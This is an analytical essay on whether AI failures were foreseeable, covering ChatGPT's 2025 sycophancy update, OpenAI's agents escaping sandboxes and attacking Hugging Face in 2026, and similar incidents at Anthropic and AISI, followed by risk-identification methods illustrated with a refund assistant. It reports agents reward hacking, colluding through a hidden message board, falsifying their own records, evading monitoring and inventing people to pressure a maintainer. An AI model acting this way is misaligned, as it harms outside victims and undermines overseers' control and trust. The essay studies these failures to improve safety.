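Arguments about how models are made can show that surprises are likely, but not how much of an actual surprise could have been foreseen. Three episodes from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to check this. In the first, ChatGPT began flattering its users. In the second, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. In the third, other organisations reviewed their own tests after that attack and found similar incidents. The same questions apply to each: whether anyone had described this type of failure before, who saw signs of it, what the existing checks covered, how it came to light, and which cell of the fourfold table of knowns and unknowns it fits. Most of the evidence comes from the organisations responsible, which decided what to publish.

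### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company soon withdrew the update, and on 2 May it published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

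After the main training run, OpenAI refines its models by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer receives several scores, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy. As with the pharmacy chain's three agents, parts that worked separately failed in combination, though here the parts were changes to training.

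Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model in sessions they call "vibe checks", and a small number of ordinary users then tried it. None of these checks measured sycophancy. The automated results were generally good and the trial users seemed to like the model. Their approval was weaker evidence than it appeared, because the trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery could be expected to do well.

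Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none of them named sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers than to the testers' unease. It watched users' reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

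Researchers had already published studies of sycophancy in language models in 2022 and 2023, including evidence that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company's Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Other staff were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work had not yet become part of the release process.

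Sycophancy was therefore a known unknown, a risk that OpenAI had named but not measured before this release. The term was specific enough for anyone to write a test from it, unlike the pharmacy chain's register entry for "harmful advice", which was too general to suggest a test with a planted decimal error. OpenAI began adding a sycophancy test after the rollback. The testers' unease doesn't make the case an unknown known, because it reached the decision-makers, though without a description of the problem.

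OpenAI had identified sycophancy as a failure mode but was less prepared for how people had come to use ChatGPT. It wrote that many now asked for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year before and had not made a primary focus. Such use makes sycophancy more dangerous, because a chatbot that applauds a plan to cut off one's family could do far more damage than one that overpraises a poem.

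The company promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, offer some users an optional early trial and announce even subtle updates. It also said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. This last promise covers the widest range of failures because, unlike a sycophancy test, a rule that lets unexplained unease stop a launch might catch a problem nobody has identified. The rule would also cause some needless delays.

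### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents inside sandboxes, computers set up to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. To do better on the test, the agents found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. One internal research model, never meant for release, drove most of the activity.

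The report and its shorter companion, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed |
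| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a test who were using a message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents' activity brought down a shared internal service, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | Security staff took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found |
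| 7 July | The repairs were in place | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 19 July | A security alert reported unusual use of credentials | Staff investigated, began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

By 8 July, the day after the restart, agents had built a new message board and were back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face was the first to notice, through AI-assisted detection according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the intruders were its own agents.

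The message board is a clear example of an unknown known. One team had seen an agent using it in May, and the responders on 27 June had identified it as part of what set off the alert. Yet on 5 July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know that it existed or why it mattered, so they treated the outage as a break-in through faulty software. Their repairs happened to erase the message board but did not change whatever in the models' training had led the models to build it.

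The other parts of the incident involved a mix of known and unknown risks. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents got out through software flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. Those particular flaws were unknown unknowns, but the possibility of an undiscovered flaw was a known risk, which security engineers routinely plan for by adding further barriers and watching for intruders. OpenAI had monitors that read an agent's written reasoning, and it used them on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests.

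Developers also knew already that agents cheat. They call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way they did not intend, and OpenAI itself cites a game-playing program from a decade earlier that circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had documented dozens of cases of agents violating their developers' or users' intentions across all the major AI companies. Security specialists told Axios that agents leaving their test environments was nothing new (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, 2026). They were surprised that the laboratories lacked the controls to see it happening.

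The cooperation between agents is more plausibly new. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for an outside study, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026).

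One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, afterwards listed five things she had been wrong about when she started:

- She expected a few agents to have broken out separately, or a group that OpenAI had set up to work together.
- She had read that agents were "leaving notes" for each other and suspected a garbled description of something ordinary. The main message board turned out to hold more than 70,000 messages and files from less than a week.
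- She assumed that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. In fact they had already worked out how to produce the answers, and most of those who attacked were looking for ways to get their cheating past the automated scorer.
- Agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which she had not expected.
- Some agents had tried to falsify the records of what they did. Their target was the scorer, but the same records are what a human investigator reads.

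According to OpenAI, the agents attacked in response to a scorer check they had read about online. The version of the scorer OpenAI was using did not include that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

Cotra's list is one person's recollection, but she studies this subject professionally and already knew that a break-in had happened. If she still underestimated it so badly, few people are likely to have predicted it in May. OpenAI thinks the messaging began when its models generalised from exercises in which they were allowed to work as a team, which would make it another case of training on one subject changing behaviour in another. The company could have discovered the messaging by reading what the agents were writing, and one of its teams did come across part of it. But there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI had thought to look for it before May, so mass cooperation between supposedly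 isolated agents was probably an unknown unknown to the company at that point.

### What others found when they looked

OpenAI's disclosure showed other organisations what to look for in their old records. Anthropic started its review on 23 July with tests in which its Claude models try to break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden text. It searched 141,006 past runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had identified three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. In the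 most serious case, a model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of its data.

Nobody appears to have known about any of this. Anthropic and Irregular were unaware that the connection was open, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions. The incidents were therefore unknown unknowns in the full sense, but they were knowable, because Anthropic had kept the records and finding the incidents took about a day once somebody asked. Spot checks would probably have missed them, because only six of the 141,006 runs were involved. Reading a thousand runs chosen at random would have given about a 4 per cent chance of finding one of the six. The simplest precaution was to check that the connection was closed before testing began, which Anthropic lists among the measures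 that could have prevented the incidents.

The July review was also incomplete. In September, Anthropic reported that while assembling records for METR, it had found a set of runs with internet access that the review had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The review was meant to find one mistaken assumption but relied on another, because it covered only the runs in which Anthropic believed a connection was possible. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe.

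By then Anthropic had also changed its mind about the cause. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept writing that they believed they were in a simulation. It then reran parts of the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published malicious code in a public software library, with stronger signs that the situation was real. The model still went ahead unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It does not regard these tendencies as new failure modes, because it had reported milder forms of both before. But its pre-release tests had not revealed anything this severe, because none of them combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution.

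The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught its incident while it was happening. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through a network used to hide where traffic comes from, and they stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, in 10 of which agents acted outside the limits of the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to press its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester announced further cases on the same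 day as AISI.

Unlike Anthropic, AISI knew that its agents were online, because it had given them internet access to download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, since this had not seemed necessary. Internet access was thus a known risk with an outdated estimate, but AISI says it did not anticipate that an agent would use the access to deceive real people. The 19 actions took place between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI had announced its agents' attack on 21 July. Four days is a short time for a public body to redesign its tests, but Anthropic had begun reviewing its own within two days of the announcement.

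ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports similar incidents at two other developers: a Meta model hacked another company, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, all during tests run by Irregular. According to Irregular, the Meta case involved the same environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed, so one fault contributed to incidents at both Meta and Anthropic. Irregular had already seen agents behave this way. Its *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes agents that attacked a simulated company's systems while doing routine office work, without anyone telling them to. Knowing that agents may do this is a strong reason to check tests for open connections, although it doesn't reveal which tests have them.

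In a notice mainly about attacks on its own systems, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking anyone. Anthropic's missed incident is a reason to be cautious about any first scan.

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Models had twice uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. In other cases, they had hidden mistakes or looked for credentials that other people had leaked. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both faster progress than the company expected and things it could have done better internally.

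Ten days later, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating a much larger number of episodes, in the tens of thousands, in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. These included getting round restrictions, leaving sandboxes and trying to avoid monitoring. The figure comes from unnamed sources and counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. It also includes some episodes from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Most of the episodes were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

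The number is also a poor guide to how many unknown unknowns there were. The companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. If 2 per cent of 500,000 runs went wrong, there would be 10,000 episodes, but all of them could be instances of one failure mode that the company had already listed. A single episode of a type nobody had seen would reveal more about unknown unknowns than thousands of repetitions of a known failure.

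### How much was unforeseen

Very little in these episodes was new at the level of broad categories, since specialists had already described flattery, cheating on a test and leaving a sandbox. AISI calls the deception it saw new, but it also says that such behaviour had until recently been largely theoretical, which means somebody had already thought of it. The cooperation at OpenAI is the best candidate for something unforeseen, and there the surprise was largely how many agents took part and how long and ambitious their joint projects were.

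Most of the surprise was about the form and scale of the behaviour. OpenAI knew that agents cheat but did not expect hundreds of them to attack another company over it. Anthropic had reported reckless behaviour but had not seen it do this much damage. Executives told Mills that models often get past restrictions with techniques a human might never have thought of. An organisation can partly protect itself against unfamiliar forms of misbehaviour by limiting what a model can reach. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in October it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training. Such a limit can stop many tricks that no one has listed, if it holds.

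Knowledge that someone had but did not pass on was decisive only at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In the flattery episode, the testers' unease reached the decision-makers, but the research on related problems did not. At Anthropic, there was no message to pass on. AISI had recorded the relevant decision but had not revisited it. Better internal reporting would have helped in some of these cases but not in others, where the remedy was to test an assumption or add a measurement.

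Outside experts interviewed for Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed the incidents on preventable weaknesses in the test environments that people had built. This seems right for Anthropic's open connection but is only partly right for OpenAI. OpenAI's agents found new flaws in a sandbox that the company had tested, although better monitoring would have shortened the episode.

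All these cases share a bias in how they were found. Users complained, a monitor raised an alarm, a victim noticed, or staff searched for something resembling an incident they had just read about. Anthropic looked for internet access because OpenAI's agents had gained it. Such searches are good at finding similar failures, so they may make failures as a whole look more familiar than they are. The 481 million records could still contain a failure unlike any previously recorded, because the scan looked for web addresses.

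Like the defence contractors of the 1960s, the organisations have a motive to call a failure unforeseeable, especially when a state attorney general has sent a subpoena, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports. But they also have a motive to call the failure a known type, because that reassures the public that nothing strange is happening inside the models. Both descriptions can be accurate at once, as they mostly are for Anthropic's incidents, and a company can choose which to stress.

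### The trouble with looking back

The main objection to reconstructions like these is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened, as in the experiments Smithson describes. To an investigator who knows about the attack on Hugging Face, the observation in May and the alert on 27 June look like steps towards it, but the staff at the time saw them among everything else that was happening.

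Suppose an on-call team handles 300 unusual alerts in a quarter, and one of them precedes a break-in. Someone looking back from the break-in sees only that alert and a bad decision, but the team would have finished very few tests if it had stopped one for each alert. Alderson's *AI safety vs security* gives a real example of this pressure, quoting Anthropic's admission that its reviewers dismissed some warnings about training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for too long. Judging the decision of 27 June fairly requires knowing how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had handled and how many were false alarms.

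OpenAI's wording is inconsistent on this point. The summary of its investigation says that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the full report, published the same day, says that they "could have". The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* rightly treats the difference as important. "Could have" is a causal claim that is hard to dispute, since stopping the tests in June would have stopped the agents in them. "Should have" means that a reasonable person with the information available in June would have acted, and hindsight distorts that judgement.

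The objection applies less to the restart on 7 July. By then investigators had found that the agents' activity had brought down an internal service and that someone had administrator-level control of it, which was alarming regardless of what happened later. The leaders did make repairs, which they presumably thought were sufficient. Still, a reader who knew nothing of Hugging Face could reasonably ask why the tests resumed before anyone had established what the agents had been doing.

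Hindsight also makes proposed remedies look better than they are. OpenAI calculates that its present monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but during the investigation it had improved their ability to recognise the behaviour involved in the incident. A fairer test would use the monitors as they stood in June and also count their false alarms. When Anthropic ran one set of new monitors on its own incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

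Documents written beforehand, such as the studies of sycophancy, OpenAI's Model Spec and METR's report of May 2026, partly protect against hindsight bias, because knowledge of the outcome cannot have influenced them. But the outcome still affects which documents we cite. Researchers have warned of so many failures that, after any accident, somebody can usually find a paper that described it. Such a paper shows that people could have thought of the failure, but not that they should have ranked it above the hundreds of others that had not happened either.

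Cotra's account is more persuasive because it goes against this bias: she reports having been badly wrong even after the attack was public. Hindsight is also fairly unlikely to distort the record of who knew about the message board, because that depends on what people had seen, not on what they should have concluded. The team in May and the responders in June had seen it, but the leaders in July had not heard of it. The board was therefore an unknown known on 5 July, whether or not the on-call staff made a reasonable decision on 27 June.

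## Structured methods for working out what could go wrong

OpenAI knew of sycophancy before its April 2025 update but had no test for it, and Anthropic never checked that its practice environment was offline. Engineers in other industries use structured methods to find such gaps before an accident. Each method makes participants respond to a prompt they did not choose, such as a word, a category, a component or an imagined disaster. Without these prompts, a group tends to go over the dangers it already had in mind.

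Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, found more than 100 techniques in an international standard and in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They selected ten for companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They warn that risk managers elsewhere will find the techniques obvious, and that AI companies will need more than these.

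Suppose an online clothes shop wants a customer-service assistant that can issue refunds. The assistant reads the customer's messages, looks up the order, applies the returns policy and can refund up to £200 by itself. An employee approves larger refunds. Before the first meeting, the shop's risk register lists two obvious risks: the assistant may misquote the policy, and it may be rude.

### Starting from other people's lists

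The quickest way to add risks to the register is to read a taxonomy, a list of known risks sorted into categories. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that IBM uses with its business customers. It groups risks by whether they come from what goes into the model, the model's operation, its output, or outside the technology. Reading it would give the shop at least three new entries. A customer might slip an instruction into a message ("the manager has approved this refund"), which is known as prompt injection. The assistant might disclose other people's addresses from the order records. The model supplier's terms may also not permit this use.

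A taxonomy addresses the simplest kind of blind spot, which is not knowing what others have already learned. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) offer their catalogue in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* as a checklist for this reason. They say that reviewing such a list makes an oversight much less likely. This is plausible, but they support it with reasoning and did not measure the effect.

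Some taxonomies can also suggest risks that nobody has listed. Koessler and Schuett describe a grid by Google DeepMind researchers, with the technical sources of an AI system's wrong goals along one side and the routes from those goals to catastrophe along the other. Some cells had no published scenario, and researchers can try to work out whether and how those combinations could occur. But the grid doesn't cover sources or routes that its designers left out.

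Taxonomies can seem more complete than they are. Designers usually want categories that cover everything, which is easy at the top level. "Technical failures" and "other failures" cover every possible accident, but they are too vague for a team to test. Koessler and Schuett expect any taxonomy to miss some risks, so they advise companies to keep at least two that complement each other and to revise them every three to six months. That is a lot of work, since one Google DeepMind taxonomy of language-model risks took 23 authors.

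Databases of past incidents are another source, with a different bias. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many of them depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that drew the most attention rather than the most likely or most harmful ones. A chatbot that promises a customer a free coat makes a better news story than one that keeps turning down valid claims from people who write poor English. The refusals probably go unreported because each customer sees only one, so a team that worked only from reported incidents could miss the problem.

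A long list of risks also makes it hard to decide which ones matter. Taxonomies range from ten risks to thousands, according to *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025). The IBM researchers took five risks from the Atlas and asked five specialists when each would apply. They turned the specialists' 14 conditions into three questionnaires. The project's owner answers the first when defining the use, and data scientists answer the second when the company acquires a model and the third when they deploy it. For the refund assistant, the answers would flag prompt injection, because it will read text written by strangers who can see its replies and may be malicious.

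Piorkowski and colleagues also recommend flagging a risk when the supplier's documents don't mention it. If nothing shows whether the supplier screened the training data for abusive language, abusive output stays on the list. This avoids treating a lack of information as evidence that nothing is there, the mistake that worried Rumsfeld's commission. Still, the questionnaires can only select risks from an existing list. They also leave out effects on society, such as those on the shop's call-centre staff. The researchers present them as an initial design, illustrated with a chatbot for a visitor centre.

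### Distorting one function at a time

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team writes down what a system is supposed to do, applies a fixed set of guide words to that description to suggest deviations, and asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. The shop's description might read: "When a customer returns an item, pay back what they paid, once, to the card they used, within five days."

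| Guide word | Deviation | New entry in the register |
|---|---|---|
| No | The customer gets no money | The payment system rejects the refund, but the assistant tells the customer it has gone through |
| More | The customer gets too much | The assistant pays back the full price of a coat bought with a discount code |
| More | The customer gets two refunds | The customer asks again in a new chat before the first refund shows on the order |
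| Other than | The money goes to a different card | A thief who has got into the customer's account asks for the refund on a new card |
| Late | The money arrives after five days | The customer gives up and has the bank reverse the charge, so the shop pays twice |

These are all slight distortions of normal operation rather than exotic AI failures. People tend to overlook them because they picture a system as either working or breaking down. The guide words are fixed in advance, so the team has to consider "late" even if it seems uninteresting.

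The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is looser than HAZOP. The team again uses guide words, such as "timing" and "amount", but to prompt questions that begin "what if", often about the whole system and its surroundings. What if a courier strike delays 5,000 parcels in one week? What if the employee who approves large refunds is on holiday? The second question adds an entry, because the assistant would keep promising refunds that nobody was there to approve. SWIFT depends more than HAZOP on who takes part, because somebody who has worked through a courier strike will ask about one.

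Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) divides the system into elements. For each, the team lists the ways it can fail, the causes, the effects and any existing safeguards. The shop's elements include the language model, the order lookup, the policy document, the payment tool and the approval queue. Most people at the meeting will want to discuss the language model, but the method also requires them to review the policy document. When they do, someone remembers that the shop extends its returns period every Christmas, and the team adds a new entry: the assistant could go on using last year's version. Because FMEA examines elements one at a time, it is poorly suited to failures that occur even when every element works as intended.

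### Working backwards from a harm

The fishbone method works backwards from a harm to its causes. The team picks a harm, such as the shop losing £60,000 in one weekend to customers who falsely report lost parcels, and writes it at the head of a diagram. It draws a bone for each category of cause, such as equipment, people, methods and surroundings, and then keeps asking "why?" until the answers stop being useful.

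| Bone | Cause | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The payment tool limits each refund to £200 but sets no limit on the total | The shop copied the rule from its human staff, who could deal with only a few dozen claims a day |
| Methods | The assistant takes the customer's word that a parcel is lost | The courier's records reach the shop a day late |
| People | Nobody notices until Monday | The fraud team doesn't work at weekends |
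| Surroundings | Hundreds of people make the same claim | Someone has posted a message that works on a forum |

The team adds the missing limit on the total, the unstaffed weekend and the shared message to the register. It missed them in the HAZOP because it applied the guide words to a single refund, and this loss takes at least 300 refunds that each look ordinary. The fishbone is good for finding the conditions that let a small fault become a large loss.

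Koessler and Schuett set out the limits of the fishbone diagram. A team that leaves out a category will miss the causes in it. On subjects that people have already thought about at length, the diagram may only organize what they know. It also can't represent loops. For example, easy refunds might lead more customers to make false claims, and the shop might then use those conversations as examples of good service when it adjusts the assistant. Each problem would make the other worse. A causal map can show this because the team can draw arrows between events in any direction. A fishbone also needs a harm to start from, so it can only find new causes of harms the team has already identified.

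System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) also works backwards, but it is based on the idea that harm can come from interactions between parts that have not failed. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, the states of the system that could lead to them, and the constraints that should keep the system out of those states. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, what actions each controller can take and what feedback it gets. For every control action, the team asks whether harm could follow if the controller omitted it, took it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or continued it for too long or stopped it too soon. Finally, the team looks for reasons a controller might act in any of these ways.

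In an aviation example that Koessler and Schuett quote, the wheel-speed signal may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working, so both of the aircraft's brake controllers work from false information about the wheels. The refund assistant has a similar weakness. The employee who approves large refunds is a controller, and one unsafe action is to approve a refund that the customer isn't due. A careful employee might do this because the only feedback is the assistant's own summary, which omits that the customer kept one of the items. The register therefore gains an entry for a safeguard that depends on the assistant it is supposed to check. An FMEA might well have recorded human approval as an existing safeguard without examining it further.

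STPA takes a lot of work to learn and carry out, and it has no standard procedure. Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with bow tie analysis, which is simpler, and keeping STPA for complicated cases. A bow tie diagram shows an unwanted event in the middle, with its causes and preventive measures on one side and its consequences and responses on the other.

### Imagining other futures, and imagining failure

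In all the entries so far, the team has assumed that the shop's surroundings stay roughly as they are. In scenario analysis, the team considers how they might change. In a common version, it picks two driving forces, combines them into four possible futures and discusses the risks in each. For the shop, the forces might be whether customers send their own AI agents to claim refunds and whether refunds become instant and irreversible. If both happen, an agent could try a thousand wordings of a false claim overnight, and the shop could not get the money back. Koessler and Schuett note that there is little evidence that such scenarios come true, and that the method gives no guidance on which forces to pick. A scenario can reveal a missing safeguard even if it never happens, so the first limitation matters less here than the second. Without guidance, a team will tend to pick forces it already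 worries about.

The premortem is meant to overcome people's reluctance to find fault with their own plan. Before the project starts, the leader announces that it has failed, and everyone gives plausible reasons why. The team then changes the plan. Criticising the refund assistant a week before launch might seem disloyal, but in a premortem the leader has asked everyone to explain why it failed. An engineer who would otherwise have stayed quiet may write that the team tested the assistant only with polite customers.

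The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in 2007. Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic literature on it "thin" and says that Klein cited only one piece of research. It was a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington on prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has already happened and then explaining it. The popular version of the result, repeated in The Handbook Co.'s *How to stress test a big decision*, is that prospective hindsight improved people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by about 30 per cent. The product-management site Product on Purpose says that this figure measures how many reasons people gave and does not show that they made better decisions.

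On the narrower reading, someone who gives 13 reasons instead of 10 may have found three more real dangers, or may have reworded the same one, such as too small a budget, three more times. To judge whether the method uncovers unknown unknowns, we would need to know how many of the extra reasons were both true and new to the team. Product on Purpose also finds good support for the claim that premortems reduce overconfidence, but no strong evidence that projects turn out better afterwards.

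Premortems may also have a side effect. In a series of studies reported in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), they reduced overconfidence but made people more inclined to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. The shop's team might list fraudsters and unreliable couriers but never write that it chose the launch date before seeing any test results. The leader could counter this by asking everyone for at least one reason that would be the team's own fault.

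### Do the methods find more?

It is hard to tell whether one method finds more causes of accidents than another. The inventors of STPA claim that it has identified more than other techniques. Koessler and Schuett report that its advantage is still disputed, and that it may find different causes rather than additional ones. Counts of causes are also unreliable, because a team can split one cause into two, and a team that tries two methods in turn will use what it learned from the first when applying the second. A better comparison would give the same system to separate teams, each using a different method, and later check their lists against the failures that occurred. Until someone does this for AI systems, the best argument for using several methods is that they start from different places, as the refund example suggests.

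The evidence is better for tools that help AI developers foresee harms. *Farsight* (2024) describes one for people who build applications by writing prompts, the instructions given to a language model. The tool compares the prompt with more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database and displays a stronger alert when it finds more close matches. It also shows related reports and possible uses and harms suggested by a language model. In the full version, but not the "Lite" one, the developer can extend these into a tree that branches from uses to the people affected and then to the harms they might suffer.

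The researchers tested both versions with 42 people at Google, including software engineers, product managers and linguists. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, the harms that an email summariser might cause. They then worked on a different application using the full tool, the Lite version or a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice on foreseeing harms with a published taxonomy. Finally, they listed harms without help again, this time for an article summariser.

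| What participants used in between (14 people each) | Average change in number of harms listed unaided |
|---|---|
| Full tool | +2.42 |
| Lite version | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

Practice alone is unlikely to explain the gains, because the people with the written guide had the same practice and did not improve. Many participants also said they had gone from considering the feature in general to considering particular uses and particular people. One said their attention had moved from protecting the AI company to the end users. The full tool did no better than the simpler one in this test, so the tree may add little to what people can later do by themselves. The result for the written guide suggests that handing out a taxonomy is not enough. The researchers suspect that the guide tired some people out, since three of them listed fewer harms afterwards.

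The study gives less information about the quality of the harms. Seven raters, including four of the study's authors, scored how likely and how severe the harms were, and found no significant change after any of the three aids. But the raters agreed only slightly, averaging 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The extra harms could therefore have been better or worse than the earlier ones without the scores showing it. Participants also made the second list soon after using the tool, and it concerned another summariser, so the study does not show whether the habit would last or carry over to something like a refund assistant.

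The alert in *Farsight* also shows the problem with relying on past incidents. A prompt that resembles many reported failures triggers a warning, and one that resembles none gets a neutral symbol. That symbol may mean that the application is harmless, or that nobody has yet reported the way it fails. The language model's suggestions of possible harms partly make up for this. In the paper's invented example, a teacher is building a tool to give feedback on essays. The news reports she sees are mostly about students cheating, but the model's suggestions lead her to consider harms to her own pupils.

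### Stretching the methods to fit general-purpose models

HAZOP suited the refund assistant because the shop could write down what a refund should be. The developer of the underlying model can't do the same, because the model has no single intended function. If the function is "answer the user's question", the guide word "other than" covers every wrong, dangerous or irrelevant answer in every subject. FMEA has a similar problem, since a neural network doesn't divide into parts with separate jobs. Ziosi and colleagues say that general-purpose systems strain methods developed for bounded, deterministic ones. Koessler and Schuett left out many traditional techniques designed for hardware, and the ten they selected don't include HAZOP or FMEA.

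The methods still work on the bounded activities around a model. Koessler and Schuett suggested in 2023 that a company could draw a fishbone diagram for a model that avoids being shut down during a test. One question they proposed was whether there are times when nobody is checking what the model is doing. Three years later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from tests on which the company was not running its reasoning monitors. The question would have been one of many, and hindsight makes it stand out, but asking it did not require knowing how the agents would behave.

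Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapt the methods more thoroughly. They examine four aspects of a system rather than dividing it into parts: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (the inputs, tools and settings through which it can act), and the areas of life it can affect. Assessors work down from these headings to individual hazards. The framework supplies examples at the lowest level, but assessors have to add their own for the system they are assessing. Affordances deserve a separate heading because, according to Ziosi and colleagues, many developers' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and is inclined to do, and cover what it can reach less systematically. The incidents of summer 2026 depended on one such affordance, access to the internet.

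Assessors then apply three kinds of analysis. In bottleneck analysis, they suppose that one aspect reaches the highest level plausible for the system while everything else stays constant. In competence-incompetence analysis, they look separately for harm the system causes by failing at something and harm it causes by succeeding. In the third, they look at how aspects combine.

If the refund assistant became as persuasive as it plausibly could, it might talk customers out of refunds they were entitled to. This risk is missing from the register because the team has so far looked mostly for malfunctions and fraud. Here the harm would come from the assistant doing something very well, and the shop's figures would improve, with fewer refunds and shorter conversations. If the assistant could also see each customer's history, it might learn to press hardest on those who rarely complain. Wisakanto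 and colleagues say that harm from competence is often harder to foresee than harm from incompetence, which standard measures such as accuracy can detect. They also expect harm from competence to be larger.

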